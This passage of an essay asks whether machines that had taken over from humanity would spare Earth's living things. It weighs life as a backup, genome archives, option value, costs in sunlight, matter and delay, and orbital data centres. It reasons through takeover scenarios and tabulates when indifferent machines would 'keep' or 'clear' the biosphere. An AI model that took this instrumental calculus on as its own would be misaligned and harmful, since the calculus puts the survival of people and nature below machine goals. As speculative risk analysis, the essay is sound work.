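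Mills and colleagues attribute the long wait for intelligence to the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The air has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Humans could not have evolved much earlier, however easy the other evolutionary steps were.

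This is a good answer to Carter, but it does not explain why, as far as anyone knows, no animal other than humans built a machine in the 400 million years when the air was suitable. Humans did not exist for most of that time, so they cannot have held the others back. If the average wait under modern conditions is 400 million years, the chance of another technological species in the next billion years is about 92%. If the average wait is 10 billion years, the chance is about 10%. We cannot tell from one example which is closer to the truth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. Intelligence became more likely, but the model still assigned more than 60% probability to waiting times so long that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

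The odds would be better if close relatives of humans survived. Big Think describes a flightless bird, a kind of rail, that died out when the sea covered its island. When the water fell, rails from Madagascar flew in again, and their descendants lost the ability to fly just as the first ones had. Similarly, another toolmaker might evolve sooner from chimpanzees than from crows. But losing the ability to fly is a much simpler change than gaining the ability to build a computer. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, but that is a poor guide to the average wait because it comes from the one lineage that succeeded.

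On Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), 93 forecasters put the chance at 40%. Forecasters usually improve by learning when they were wrong, but nobody can do that on this question, so the figure is little more than a poll. Still, it falls between the 10% and 92% above, and nobody has good grounds for a more precise figure. The estimate applies only if complex animals survive and the air stays fit for them. Machines that let oxygen levels fall to reduce rust would lose this backup.

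### Would the new civilisation have the old one's goals?

A machine that valued its own goals would also need the new civilisation to pursue the goals of the old one. This goal continuity is g in the formula. Few people have studied it, even for human societies. In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, MichaelA (2020) recommends a talk by Karim Jebari on how closely a recovered civilisation would resemble one that had never collapsed, and calls the question crucial and neglected.

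If the new civilisation knew nothing of the old one, g would be close to zero. An AI built by the descendants of crows 100 million years later would have no reason to care about pi, and might even dismantle what was left of the machine that had been calculating it.

The old machine could leave instructions. Turchin and Denkenberger's lunar archive is a human version of this idea. They hope that a future species will find the archive, learn how humanity died, and in return bring people back from their DNA. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain by betraying the other. The finders could take the information and revive no one, and the dead could do nothing about it. A machine would find it harder than humans to get its side of the bargain, because its finders would have to switch on a powerful AI they had not designed and could not be sure of controlling.

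They would also have to find the message and understand it. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), the AI researcher discusses how humans might advise a species that evolved after them. Anything on the Earth's surface soon ends up deep underground, and another species might share too few of our concepts to decipher a library. The storage medium must also last. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a nickel disc that should last about 10,000 years and clay plates in a salt mine that should last a million. Either might reach the descendants of human survivors, but for a new species the two researchers recommend a site under the Moon's surface, marked by a pattern of trenches or small craters.

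Christiano would want a human message to include a warning about AI that does not do what its makers intend. If both archives survived, the finders might read the humans' warning before the machine's request.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finders have a one-in-two chance of discovering the machine's archive, a one-in-two chance of understanding it and a one-in-ten chance of following its instructions. Then g is one in 40. That is better than the one in 100 in the earlier example, but all the improvement comes from the archive. Life provides only someone to read it and carry out the instructions. An archive therefore makes life more useful as a backup, but also easier to replace, because a robot in a vault could read the same archive sooner and would be more likely to follow it.

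A machine might instead value intelligence for its own sake and accept any thinking species as heir to the planet. Then g would be high whoever did the rebuilding, and the machine would have a reason to keep forests and oceans in which new minds could evolve. But this depends on the machine having an unusual final goal, and the backup argument does not show that it would have one. Such a machine might also decide that it could create more intelligence by clearing the forests and building computers.

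Machines whose goals came from people are a more plausible case. If designers had given the first AI broadly human values, people who started again might give the next one similar values, and g could be substantial even without an archive. But a machine with human values would probably want to keep people and at least some wild nature anyway, so it would need the backup argument less.

Training the survivors looks more promising. Machines could teach a human population how to restart the old system, give them tools and spare parts, and have them practise. This is close to A. Nobody's emergency caretakers, except that these people would need enough freedom to farm and improvise. They could restore the old AI, with its old goals, within years instead of having to invent a new one over thousands of years.

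People can pass on a duty like this for a long time. The Japanese have rebuilt the wooden shrine at Ise about every 20 years since the seventh century, resuming even after civil wars interrupted the practice for more than a century. But the builders at Ise want the shrine, while caretakers freed by an outage might prefer to leave the machines switched off. The longer the outage lasted, the less reason their children would have to obey.

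Trained people would also have an advantage over a vault that shared the other machines' design flaw, because if they understood the system, they might find and fix the flaw before switching anything back on. Neither crows nor robots with the same flaw could do this.

The backup argument therefore holds only for keeping capable humans. If trained people had an even chance of being able to rebuild, and an even chance of choosing to restore the old goals, r × g would be a quarter. For wild nature without people, even the forecasters' 40% combined with a g of one in 40 gives only one in 100, assuming an archive that lasts 100 million years. Machines following this reasoning would keep towns, farms, woodland and the living things that people need. They would have much less reason to keep wilderness, which would mainly be useful as a backup if the people died too.

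## Could records or a small sample replace the living biosphere?

Machines that had little use for wilderness as a backup might still want to learn from it. Legal Planet compared a coral reef to an immense database. But databases are easy to copy, and machines that had copied the information in a reef might see no reason to keep the reef itself.

### What could machines learn from living things?

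Living things have solved many problems that engineers also face. Factories make ammonia for fertiliser at more than 400 °C and at least 100 times normal air pressure, while soil bacteria make it with an enzyme at soil temperature. Some bacteria fight viruses by storing snippets of viral DNA and cutting up any matching DNA, and biologists have turned this immune system into the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Spider silk is stronger than steel of the same weight. A forest recycles most of its nutrients without anyone managing it.

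Evolution found these solutions by trial and error on an enormous scale. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the number of living cells at about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, most of them bacteria and similar microbes. By common estimates, these microbes produce about 1.7 × 10<sup>30</sup> new cells a year, and roughly one in 300 carries a new mutation. That makes more than 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> mutations a year. Most are useless or harmful, but natural selection has kept the useful ones for over three billion years.

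However, evolution keeps only what helps organisms reproduce, which is often not what an engineer would want. Most crops store about 1% of the solar energy that reaches them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. Machines would probably learn more from life about chemistry than about generating power.

Some writers on AI risk think machines would also study life to prepare for meeting aliens. Hostile aliens could threaten any civilisation, and Earth is the only known example of how life and intelligence arise, so even a machine whose only goal was to make gold atoms would have a reason to study its own origins.

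According to a related argument, a simulation contains only the consequences of what its maker already knows, so a machine must look to the outside world for new patterns, and no known place has more of them than Earth. A machine built to make paperclips might one day compete with one built to make screwdrivers, and it could not predict which lesson from those patterns would decide the contest. It would have reason to leave life alone, because if it interfered, it would end up studying the effects of its own actions.

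Both arguments give machines some reason to study life, but neither shows that studying it would be the best use of the land. If aliens had also handed over to machines, Earth's machines might learn more about those alien machines by studying one another than by studying living things. They might learn more from organisms designed for experiments than from watching a forest, and each century of watching would tend to teach them less than the one before. The claim about simulations is partly wrong, since programs that play chess against themselves have found strategies that surprised grandmasters. But a specimen could reveal a previously unknown enzyme that a simulation couldn't.

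### How much is there to store?

Landenmark and colleagues estimated the amount of DNA on Earth by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size (the amount of DNA in a full set). They got 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> bases, the chemical letters of DNA, with an uncertainty of about two thirds either way. This DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes. Storing its sequence would take about 10<sup>21</sup> computers, each with the average storage capacity of the four most powerful supercomputers of the time.

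This number is so large because it counts every copy. Nearly all the cells in an oak tree contain the same genome, and other oaks have almost the same one. A library would need each sequence only once. There may be about 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. Assuming 4.5 billion bases for each, the average that Landenmark and colleagues used for animals, probably overestimates the total, since most species are insects with smaller genomes. Estimates for microbes vary far more, but one of the highest is a trillion species, and microbial genomes average about 3.2 million bases. DNA has four letters, so each base takes two bits to store.

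| What machines store | Bases | 30-terabyte hard drives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of all DNA on Earth | 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> | About 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One genome from each of a trillion microbial species | 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | About 27,000 |
| One genome from each of 8.7 million complex species | 3.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | About 320 |

The whole library would fit in one large data centre, and the part covering complex species would fit in a small room. Members of a species have different genomes, but two people differ at only about one base in 1,000. If other species varied about as much, storing just the differences for 1,000 members of each species would roughly double the storage needed.

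Landenmark and colleagues defend counting every copy of a DNA sequence because genetically identical organisms interact with different neighbours, and because most species need a minimum number of members to survive. These are good reasons to count copies when measuring a working biosphere, but repetition doesn't make the sequences harder to store.

### What would a library of genomes leave out?

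A library would contain only what someone had collected. Biologists have named roughly two million species but have never grown most microbes in a laboratory. A spoonful of soil can contain thousands of kinds of microbes. Machines that cleared the land today would therefore destroy many genomes that nobody had sequenced.

A genome also does nothing without a cell. In 2010, Craig Venter's team built a complete bacterial genome from chemicals, but had to put it into a living cell of a related species to make it work. Animals are harder to recreate. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died in 2000. Scientists had frozen some of its skin cells, and in 2003 a cross between an ibex and a domestic goat carried a clone to term. The clone died within minutes because its lungs had not formed properly. Landenmark and colleagues compare such attempts to rebuilding software from destroyed hardware, and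 say they are still at an early stage.

Sequences don't record how species depend on each other either. The grass that survives at 65 °C needs its fungus and virus to do so, but someone who had all three genomes would not know to combine the organisms. There are about 38 trillion possible pairs among 8.7 million species. Most of these pairs never meet, but finding the ones that depend on each other requires observing them alive.

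Some animals learn behaviour from their parents that is not encoded in their DNA. When conservationists bred whooping cranes in captivity to start a new migrating flock, the young birds had no parents to show them the way south, so people in ultralight aircraft led them from Wisconsin to Florida. Machines could film such behaviour before clearing an animal's habitat, but they would first have to know which behaviour to film.

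Stored genomes also miss whatever evolves after they are collected. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli* bacteria into 12 flasks and began moving a little of each population to fresh food every day. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in all the flasks from the start but that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. A copy of the original genome would not have included this ability. But Lenski needed only 12 flasks to observe it, and machines could run millions of such experiments in a warehouse.

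### How well can AI read and design life?

Even a complete library would be of limited use to machines that couldn't understand it. AI can now read parts of it well. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model that works somewhat like a language model but is trained on DNA, using 9 trillion bases from every major branch of life. Evo 2 can predict which mutations are harmful, including ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without special training for that task. Its training data is only about 0.02% of the size of the library of complex species estimated above. According to the paper, biologists still can't predict the effects of many changes to genomes.

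AI can also design small genomes. *Evo 2*, an update from the Arc Institute, which helped develop the AI model of the same name, describes using the model to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses have only 11 genes, compared with about 20,000 in a human. The researchers also first trained the model further on thousands of similar natural viruses.

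Designing single proteins has gone further. Anthropic had two of its Claude models design proteins to bind to 16 chosen targets, with no human input in the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and got clear results for 15 targets. The models succeeded with 14 of those, and 27% of all their designs worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence that proteins designed by general-purpose models, using reasoning and code, bind to five targets.

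### Does this make living nature more valuable or less?

Much of this skill comes from studying nature. An essay by couteiral, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, explains how AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, uses evidence from evolution. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. If two of them touch, a mutation in one often needs a matching mutation in the other, or the protein falls apart. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with its relatives in other organisms, finds amino acids that tend to change together, and infers that they touch.

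The essay also describes a test of how well such systems' predictions reflect physics. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with the smallest one, which removed the parts that hold the ATP. Four leading models still predicted that the ATP would stay in place. The models made the same prediction when the researchers instead used bulky amino acids that left no room for the ATP. They seem to have relied on resemblance to proteins in their training data.

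A model can therefore lack abilities when its training data has gaps. For safety, Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model did worse on human viruses, and its attempts to write their proteins were "effectively random". Machines that destroyed a whole branch of life before sampling it might have a similar gap in ability.

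More samples do give models more to use. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the developers of a newer system, ESMFold2, used sequences from soil and seawater that the AlphaFold database lacks. Models can also use the arrangement of genes. Bacterial genes with related jobs often sit close together, so in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave a model the DNA around a natural gene and had it write new genes that might do a similar job.

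But none of these models needs a living organism once it has the sequence. According to couteiral, protein models have already learned nearly all they can from evolution's record, and further progress will depend on physics and deliberate experiments. Those experiments depend more on laboratories than on wild ecosystems. Cell-free synthesis, for example, makes proteins using the working parts of broken-open cells, so it doesn't require living ones. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an AI working with an automated laboratory cut the cost of making a protein this way by 40%.

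Better AI makes unsampled life more valuable, because machines can learn more from each new genome, but it makes life they have already sampled less valuable. A reef's value to machines would rise as AI improved, then fall once they had finished recording it.

### Is it better to wait before clearing?

In 1966, biologists collected the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. Nobody had any particular use for it then, but about twenty years later its heat-resistant enzyme transformed PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. If someone had wiped out the species in 1966, nobody would have known that a useful enzyme had been lost.

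Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that even an owner who doesn't mind taking risks can benefit from delaying the development of wild land, because the owner may learn something in the meantime. This benefit is called option value, or more precisely quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it arises when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before making it.

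Suppose that clearing a forest now is worth 1 to a machine. If the machine waits, there is a 1% chance that it will discover something in the living forest worth 50. Otherwise it clears the forest later and gets only 0.9, because delay has a price. The expected value of waiting is

$$0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 0.9 = 1.391$$

Waiting is better than clearing at once, even though the forest is 99% likely to contain nothing special, because the machine can still clear it later. If the machine had to decide now whether to keep the forest for ever, keeping it would be worth only 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, and the machine would clear it.

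The result depends on how much value is lost by delaying. If clearing later is worth only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995, slightly less than clearing at once. The result also depends on how the machines learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If machines could learn a forest's uses only by taking part of it apart, they might have a reason to clear that part sooner.

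Now suppose the machine needs few resources to store sequences, frozen cells and scans that preserve a fraction s of the discoveries the forest might yield. It can then clear the forest at once and still expect a value of 1 + 0.5s. It should do so if the archive would preserve more than about 78% of those discoveries, because 1 + 0.5s is then more than 1.391.

For a single microbe, s may be close to 1. The company that developed PCR didn't need to collect *Thermus aquaticus* from Yellowstone, because its discoverers had put a sample in a public collection. For a reef or a troop of monkeys, s would be much lower with today's methods. Machines would therefore have more reason to delay clearing complex ecosystems, but that reason would weaken as their recording methods improved.

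### Which species would machines choose to save?

A machine with a limited budget for keeping species alive would have to choose among them. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a formula for ranking conservation projects, which imagines Noah deciding which animals to let onto an ark too small for all of them:

$$R = (D + U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C}$$

R is a species' priority. D is how distinctive the species is. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) suggests measuring this by how recently the species shared an ancestor with another species. U is any other value the species has, such as usefulness or beauty. ΔP is how much the project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is what the project would cost.

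The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, is the last survivor of a group that split from the ancestors of lizards and snakes about 250 million years ago. Suppose it scores 9 for distinctiveness and 1 for other value, and that spending 2 would raise its chance of survival by 0.2. Its priority is (9 + 1) × 0.2 / 2, or 1. A rat with many close relatives might score only 1 for each, but if spending 0.5 raised its chance of survival by 0.5, its priority would be (1 + 1) × 0.5 / 0.5, or 2. The rat would go first because it is much cheaper to save.

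Weitzman's earlier paper, *What to Preserve*, distinguishes diversity from beauty. It observes that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that the bird is majestic. A machine that didn't value majesty might rank a drab worm with unusual chemistry above the crane.

Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, point out that Weitzman's rule ignores how species affect each other, so it suits a gene bank or a zoo better than a forest. They extend the rule to count each species' effects on others. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, protecting the prey can be better because the predator needs it for food. A plant that feeds many insects could similarly outrank a more distinctive one.

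In both versions, the best plan gives full protection to some species, partial protection to at most one, and none to the rest. Courtois and colleagues note that this might change if each further gain in safety cost more than the last, as it often does in practice. For a machine, the cheapest protection would usually be to freeze samples. When the cost C is tiny, even an unremarkable species gets a high priority, so the rule would favour freezing samples of nearly every species and spending much more on only a few.

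### How much would have to stay alive?

Ecologists have long known that larger areas contain more species, but not in proportion. The usual rule is

$$S = cA^{z}$$

The species-area relationship is S = cA<sup>z</sup>, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z depend on the place and the kind of organism. With z at 0.25, a typical value, keeping 1% of the area preserves 0.01<sup>0.25</sup> of the species, or about 32%. Keeping 10% preserves 56%, and keeping half preserves 84%. One per cent of the Earth's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Mongolia.

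These figures are rough because they depend on z. Keeping 1% of the area saves 50% of species if z is 0.15, but only 20% if z is 0.35. The choice of land matters at least as much. The ecologist Norman Myers and colleagues reported in 2000 that 44% of plant species lived only in 25 regions whose surviving natural habitat covered 1.4% of the land. Machines that chose reserves for their variety of species could therefore save more species than the rule suggests.

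They could also do worse, because species keep disappearing from small areas for a long time after the surrounding habitat has gone. Barro Colorado became an island in 1914, when engineers flooded a valley to make the Panama Canal. It has been a protected reserve for about a century, but has lost dozens of bird species. Large predators need so much space that many small reserves might not support them. The rule also predicts little about microbes, and doesn't predict whether the survivors would form a working ecosystem.

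Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona, tested whether people could build a working ecosystem indoors. It covered 1.27 hectares and contained a small rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Over the first 16 months, the oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, equivalent to the oxygen available at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil had used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide. Much of that carbon dioxide reacted with the building's concrete, so the plants couldn't use it to replace the oxygen.

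The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman reviewed the results of Biosphere 2 in *Science* in 1996. Of the 25 vertebrate species put inside, 19 had died out. All the pollinating insects had died too, so most of the plants would eventually have died out without help. Ants and cockroaches flourished. Cohen and Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a system that provides the life support people get from nature for free.

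Biosphere 2 was a single attempt with 1980s technology, and machines could learn from its mistakes. They could also settle for simpler ecosystems. Sealed flasks of microbes have stayed alive for decades with only light from outside. But Biosphere 2 cost about $200 million to build. At the same cost per hectare, enclosing 1% of the world's land would cost around $24 quadrillion, roughly 200 times the world's annual economic output. Robot builders might cut the cost a thousandfold, but leaving the same land unenclosed would still be far cheaper.

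### Could machines freeze life and restore it later?

Frozen samples take up much less room than reserves. In 2024, Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian Institution and colleagues proposed storing frozen animal cells in craters near the Moon's south pole. Sunlight never reaches the bottoms of some of these craters, so they stay below −196 °C, cold enough to keep cells for a very long time without power. In 2021, Jekan Thanga of the University of Arizona proposed an ark in the Moon's lava tubes that would hold seeds, spores, sperm and eggs from 6.7 million species. Thanga estimated that carrying 50 samples of each species would take about 250 rocket launches.

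A machine civilisation could easily store samples, but reviving them would be harder. About 8% of plant species, many of them tropical trees, have seeds that die if they dry out, so an ordinary seed bank can't keep them. A frozen mammal embryo needs a womb. Even a complete set of healthy seedlings and newborn animals would need soil, the right microbes, and something to eat while the ecosystem developed. If machines had also let the oxygen disappear, natural processes would take millions of years to restore it. Plants release oxygen, but rotting uses up nearly all of it, so oxygen builds up only when some dead plant matter stays buried.

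Restoration is much easier if some nature survives nearby. In 1883, a volcanic eruption killed nearly everything on the Indonesian island of Krakatau. Java and Sumatra are only about 40 kilometres away, and seeds, insects and birds arrived from there by wind, by water and under their own power. Forest covered the island again within about 50 years. After the great extinctions, when new species had to evolve to replace the lost ones, recovery took around 10 million years.

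This makes the first small refuge much more valuable than any later addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using all of Earth's land is worth 1 to machines, and that there is a 5% chance they will later want living ecosystems back. If rebuilding them from freezers alone would take resources worth 1, destroying everything carries an expected loss of 0.05. To keep 1% of the land as a refuge, the machines would give up only 0.01. If the refuge cut the resources needed to rebuild the rest to 0.2, the expected loss would fall by 0.04, to 0.01. Keeping the other 99% would reduce it by at most another 0.01, but the machines would give up 0.99.

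### What would a cost-minded machine keep?

A machine that valued life only as a source of knowledge would record it before clearing it. It would sequence as many species as it could find, freeze their cells, and keep copies in several places, perhaps including the Moon. It would keep living collections of useful microbes and other organisms for experiments. The machine would probably preserve a few per cent of the land, in places with many species found nowhere else, and it would clear the least-studied places last. It would have no reason to keep the rest of the biosphere unless it had another use for it, such as the signal to possible collaborators that *epistle to the successor* recommends.

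Such a machine might save a third to a half of all species, but only a small part of the biosphere as a working system. Most of what lived in the reserves would die if industry on the other 97 or 98% of the land heated the air by 20 °C or stopped the rain. The machines would then have to enclose the reserves, which would take vast resources, rely on their frozen samples, or keep the whole planet's climate within the range that living things can tolerate.

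## What would sparing the biosphere cost?

To keep the whole planet fit for life, a successor civilisation would have to give up Earth's sunlight, most of its land and the rock underneath. Soares argues that machines with no concern for living things would not do this, because more matter and energy would help them achieve their goals.

### Why would indifferent machines consume the biosphere?

Burning all living things on Earth would release about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, as much as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 32 hours. That is tiny compared with the Sun's output, so many people expect machines to ignore the biosphere and mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that machines could do both, and would have reason to harvest a forest if it yielded more energy than harvesting it used. Similarly, a farmer with a thousand fields still harvests the smallest one if the crop is worth more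 than the labour.

Machines could also kill a forest without touching it, simply by using the sunlight it needs.

Soares expects that being useful will protect living things only until machines can make something more useful from the same atoms. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into anything better. Horses and mules lost much of this protection when cars and tractors took over their work, and their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Many of the horses alive today exist simply because people like having them around.

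After a machine takeover, the machines would compete with trees for light and land. People who expect nature to recover after humans have gone are usually imagining a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which trees could grow through the ruins because nobody would be left to clear them.

### Does it matter that the cost is small?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers people who think superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the machines to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. If Arnault gave away the same fraction of his fortune as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, he would give about $77. He could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but that is no reason to expect him to. He would also have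 to want something the gift would achieve.

The backup formula, hrg > c, gives the same answer. If machines gain nothing from living things, the left side is zero, so the condition fails for any cost, however small.

One commenter on the essay objects that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. But Arnault chose the causes himself, so the example still supports Yudkowsky's narrow point that being able to afford a gift doesn't give someone a motive to make it. Machines could have a motive to spare the biosphere if they cared slightly about life or accepted the backup argument. If they valued life as a backup, they would be willing to give up some resources to keep it, so how much they had to give up would matter to them.

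Yudkowsky also has to assume that machines can always use more energy, and he gives several reasons to expect this. Companies want an AI that keeps working on hard problems, so they would replace one that was content with a single solar panel. A lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do its work. And if an AI has a hundred goals, one that it can never finish is enough to keep it using more energy.

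Some AI systems do no more than their goal requires. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, was trained only to maximise its chance of winning, and it takes longer than necessary to finish games it is certain to win. When its developers penalised long games, the penalty either had no effect or made it play worse. A machine with a goal it could complete might also leave most of the Sun's energy unused. But that would protect Earth only if every powerful machine had such a goal, since one with a limitless goal could use whatever the others left.

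### How much sunlight would machines give up?

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth, at a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. With both distances in metres, Earth's share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} = \frac{(6.37 \times 10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.496 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

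or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, Earth will receive as much light as the whole Sun gives off in two years and three months.

This figure applies to machines that capture all of the Sun's light but never leave the solar system. For machines that settle other galaxies, Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller share of the total. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests dividing the figure by about 10<sup>20</sup>. Machines confined to Earth would lose a far larger share, about half their solar energy if they left half the planet to nature.

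### How much matter would they give up?

In 2018, the biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. That implies roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, or 2 parts in ten billion of Earth's mass. The asteroid belt contains about two million times as much material as living things do, by dry weight. Even if asteroids were only 1% carbon, they would hold more than 40,000 times as much carbon as all living things.

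Machines would therefore lose very little by leaving living matter unused, but sparing the biosphere could still be a large sacrifice because they would also have to leave most of the planet in place. Nearly 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of Earth's surface, and machines could not remove most of it without destroying the life above. Machines that needed all the solid material in the inner solar system would give up about half of it by sparing the biosphere.

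Machines might not need Earth's matter, at least for a long time. Earth's strong gravity makes it a poor place to mine. Pulling the whole planet apart would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week, compared with just over an hour for Mercury. But machines that were already capturing all the Sun's energy could supply that much, and they might want the matter for computers or spacecraft.

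The Sun contains far more matter than Earth. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on using the Sun's matter for computing, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. If machines could mine and use all of the Sun's material, Earth would make up only about 3 parts in a million of their supply.

### How much time would they lose?

The largest loss may come from delay. Each year before machines capture the Sun's full output, they lose about one five-billionth of its remaining light. Machines that planned to settle other galaxies would also have less within reach, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about one five-billionth of the part of the universe we could still affect becomes unreachable each year.

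Machines in the solar system would therefore lose as much from a delay of two years and three months as from leaving Earth its sunlight until the Sun dies. Machines that could settle the reachable universe would lose about a trillion times as much from a one-second delay as from leaving Earth that sunlight.

Sparing the biosphere could cause a delay because the first mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth. Suppose that protecting nature leaves machines with a fraction f of the industry they would otherwise have when they start expanding into space. If industry doubles in size every t years, they will fall behind by

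$$\text{delay} = t \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

If f is a tenth, industry needs about 3.3 extra doublings to catch up. If industry doubles every year, the delay is 3.3 years and loses about 7 parts in ten billion of everything the machines could achieve. If it doubles every five years, the delay is about 17 years and the loss is five times as large.

A tenth may be too pessimistic, because machines could build on land where little grows. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar farm supplying 100 gigawatts would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. At that rate, panels covering the Sahara would supply 5 to 10 times as much power as people use today. Machines could therefore expand industry a long way before running out of desert, although they would also need mines, water and somewhere for their heat and pollution to go.

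Competition could make delay far more damaging. If two groups of machines were racing to control the solar system, the one that stopped to protect forests might lose everything. Even a 1% greater chance of losing would outweigh any of the benefits of a backup considered so far. Delay would also matter more to machines that valued later rewards less, as developers often train AI to do. A machine that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about 1% of the value of its plans for each year of delay. It would also give less weight to disasters in the distant future, so a backup would be less useful to it.

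### Is the backup worth the price?

With the invented numbers from earlier, life as a backup is worth one part in a million to machines with no vault, one part in a billion to machines with one, and two parts in a trillion to machines with two. The table compares these values with the cost of sparing the biosphere.

| What machines give up | Cost, c | No vault | One vault | Two vaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
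| Earth's sunlight, as a share of the reachable universe's starlight | About 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Living matter alone, as a share of solid matter in the inner solar system | 9 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Keep | Keep | Clear |
| Earth's sunlight, as a share of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | Keep | Keep | Clear |
| Ten years of delay | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Keep | Clear | Clear |
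| The whole Earth, if machines can also mine the Sun | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| The whole Earth, as a share of solid matter in the inner solar system | 0.5 | Clear | Clear | Clear |

Whether the same backup is worth keeping therefore depends on what the machines are short of. The losses also add up. Machines with one vault should keep the biosphere if they would lose only Earth's sunlight, but they should clear it if sparing it would also delay them by three years. Nobody can estimate the benefit or the delay that precisely, so we cannot use the backup argument to predict what machines in this position would do.

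Sparing the biosphere would slow machines down most at the start, while their industry is still on Earth. Once they can build factories in space from material found there, leaving Earth alone will hardly delay them. That makes the first few decades the most dangerous for forests. But machines would also be most vulnerable then, because they would have few vaults and no distant settlements, so a living backup would be most valuable to them during those same decades.

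### Would machines rather live in space?

If machines preferred space, they might leave Earth alone even if they didn't need life as a backup. Space has no rain or night to interrupt solar power, and almost no oxygen or water to corrode metal. Forethought calculates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The best orbits follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is nearly continuous.

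Companies have already begun working on computing in orbit. In 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly its own AI chips in tight clusters of satellites. A Chinese project has put 12 computing satellites into orbit and used them to run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

SpaceX has the largest plan. In early 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and the commission agreed in November. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital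 Data Centers*, 2026).

Launching is still too expensive for orbital data centres to replace those on the ground. Forethought puts the current price at about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid solar power on Earth at about $250 per kilogram, and that whole data centres would become competitive at about $100. SpaceX could reach that price if it flew each of its Starship rockets about ten times. Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will matter much before 2030, but thinks they could make up much of the new capacity built in the following decade.

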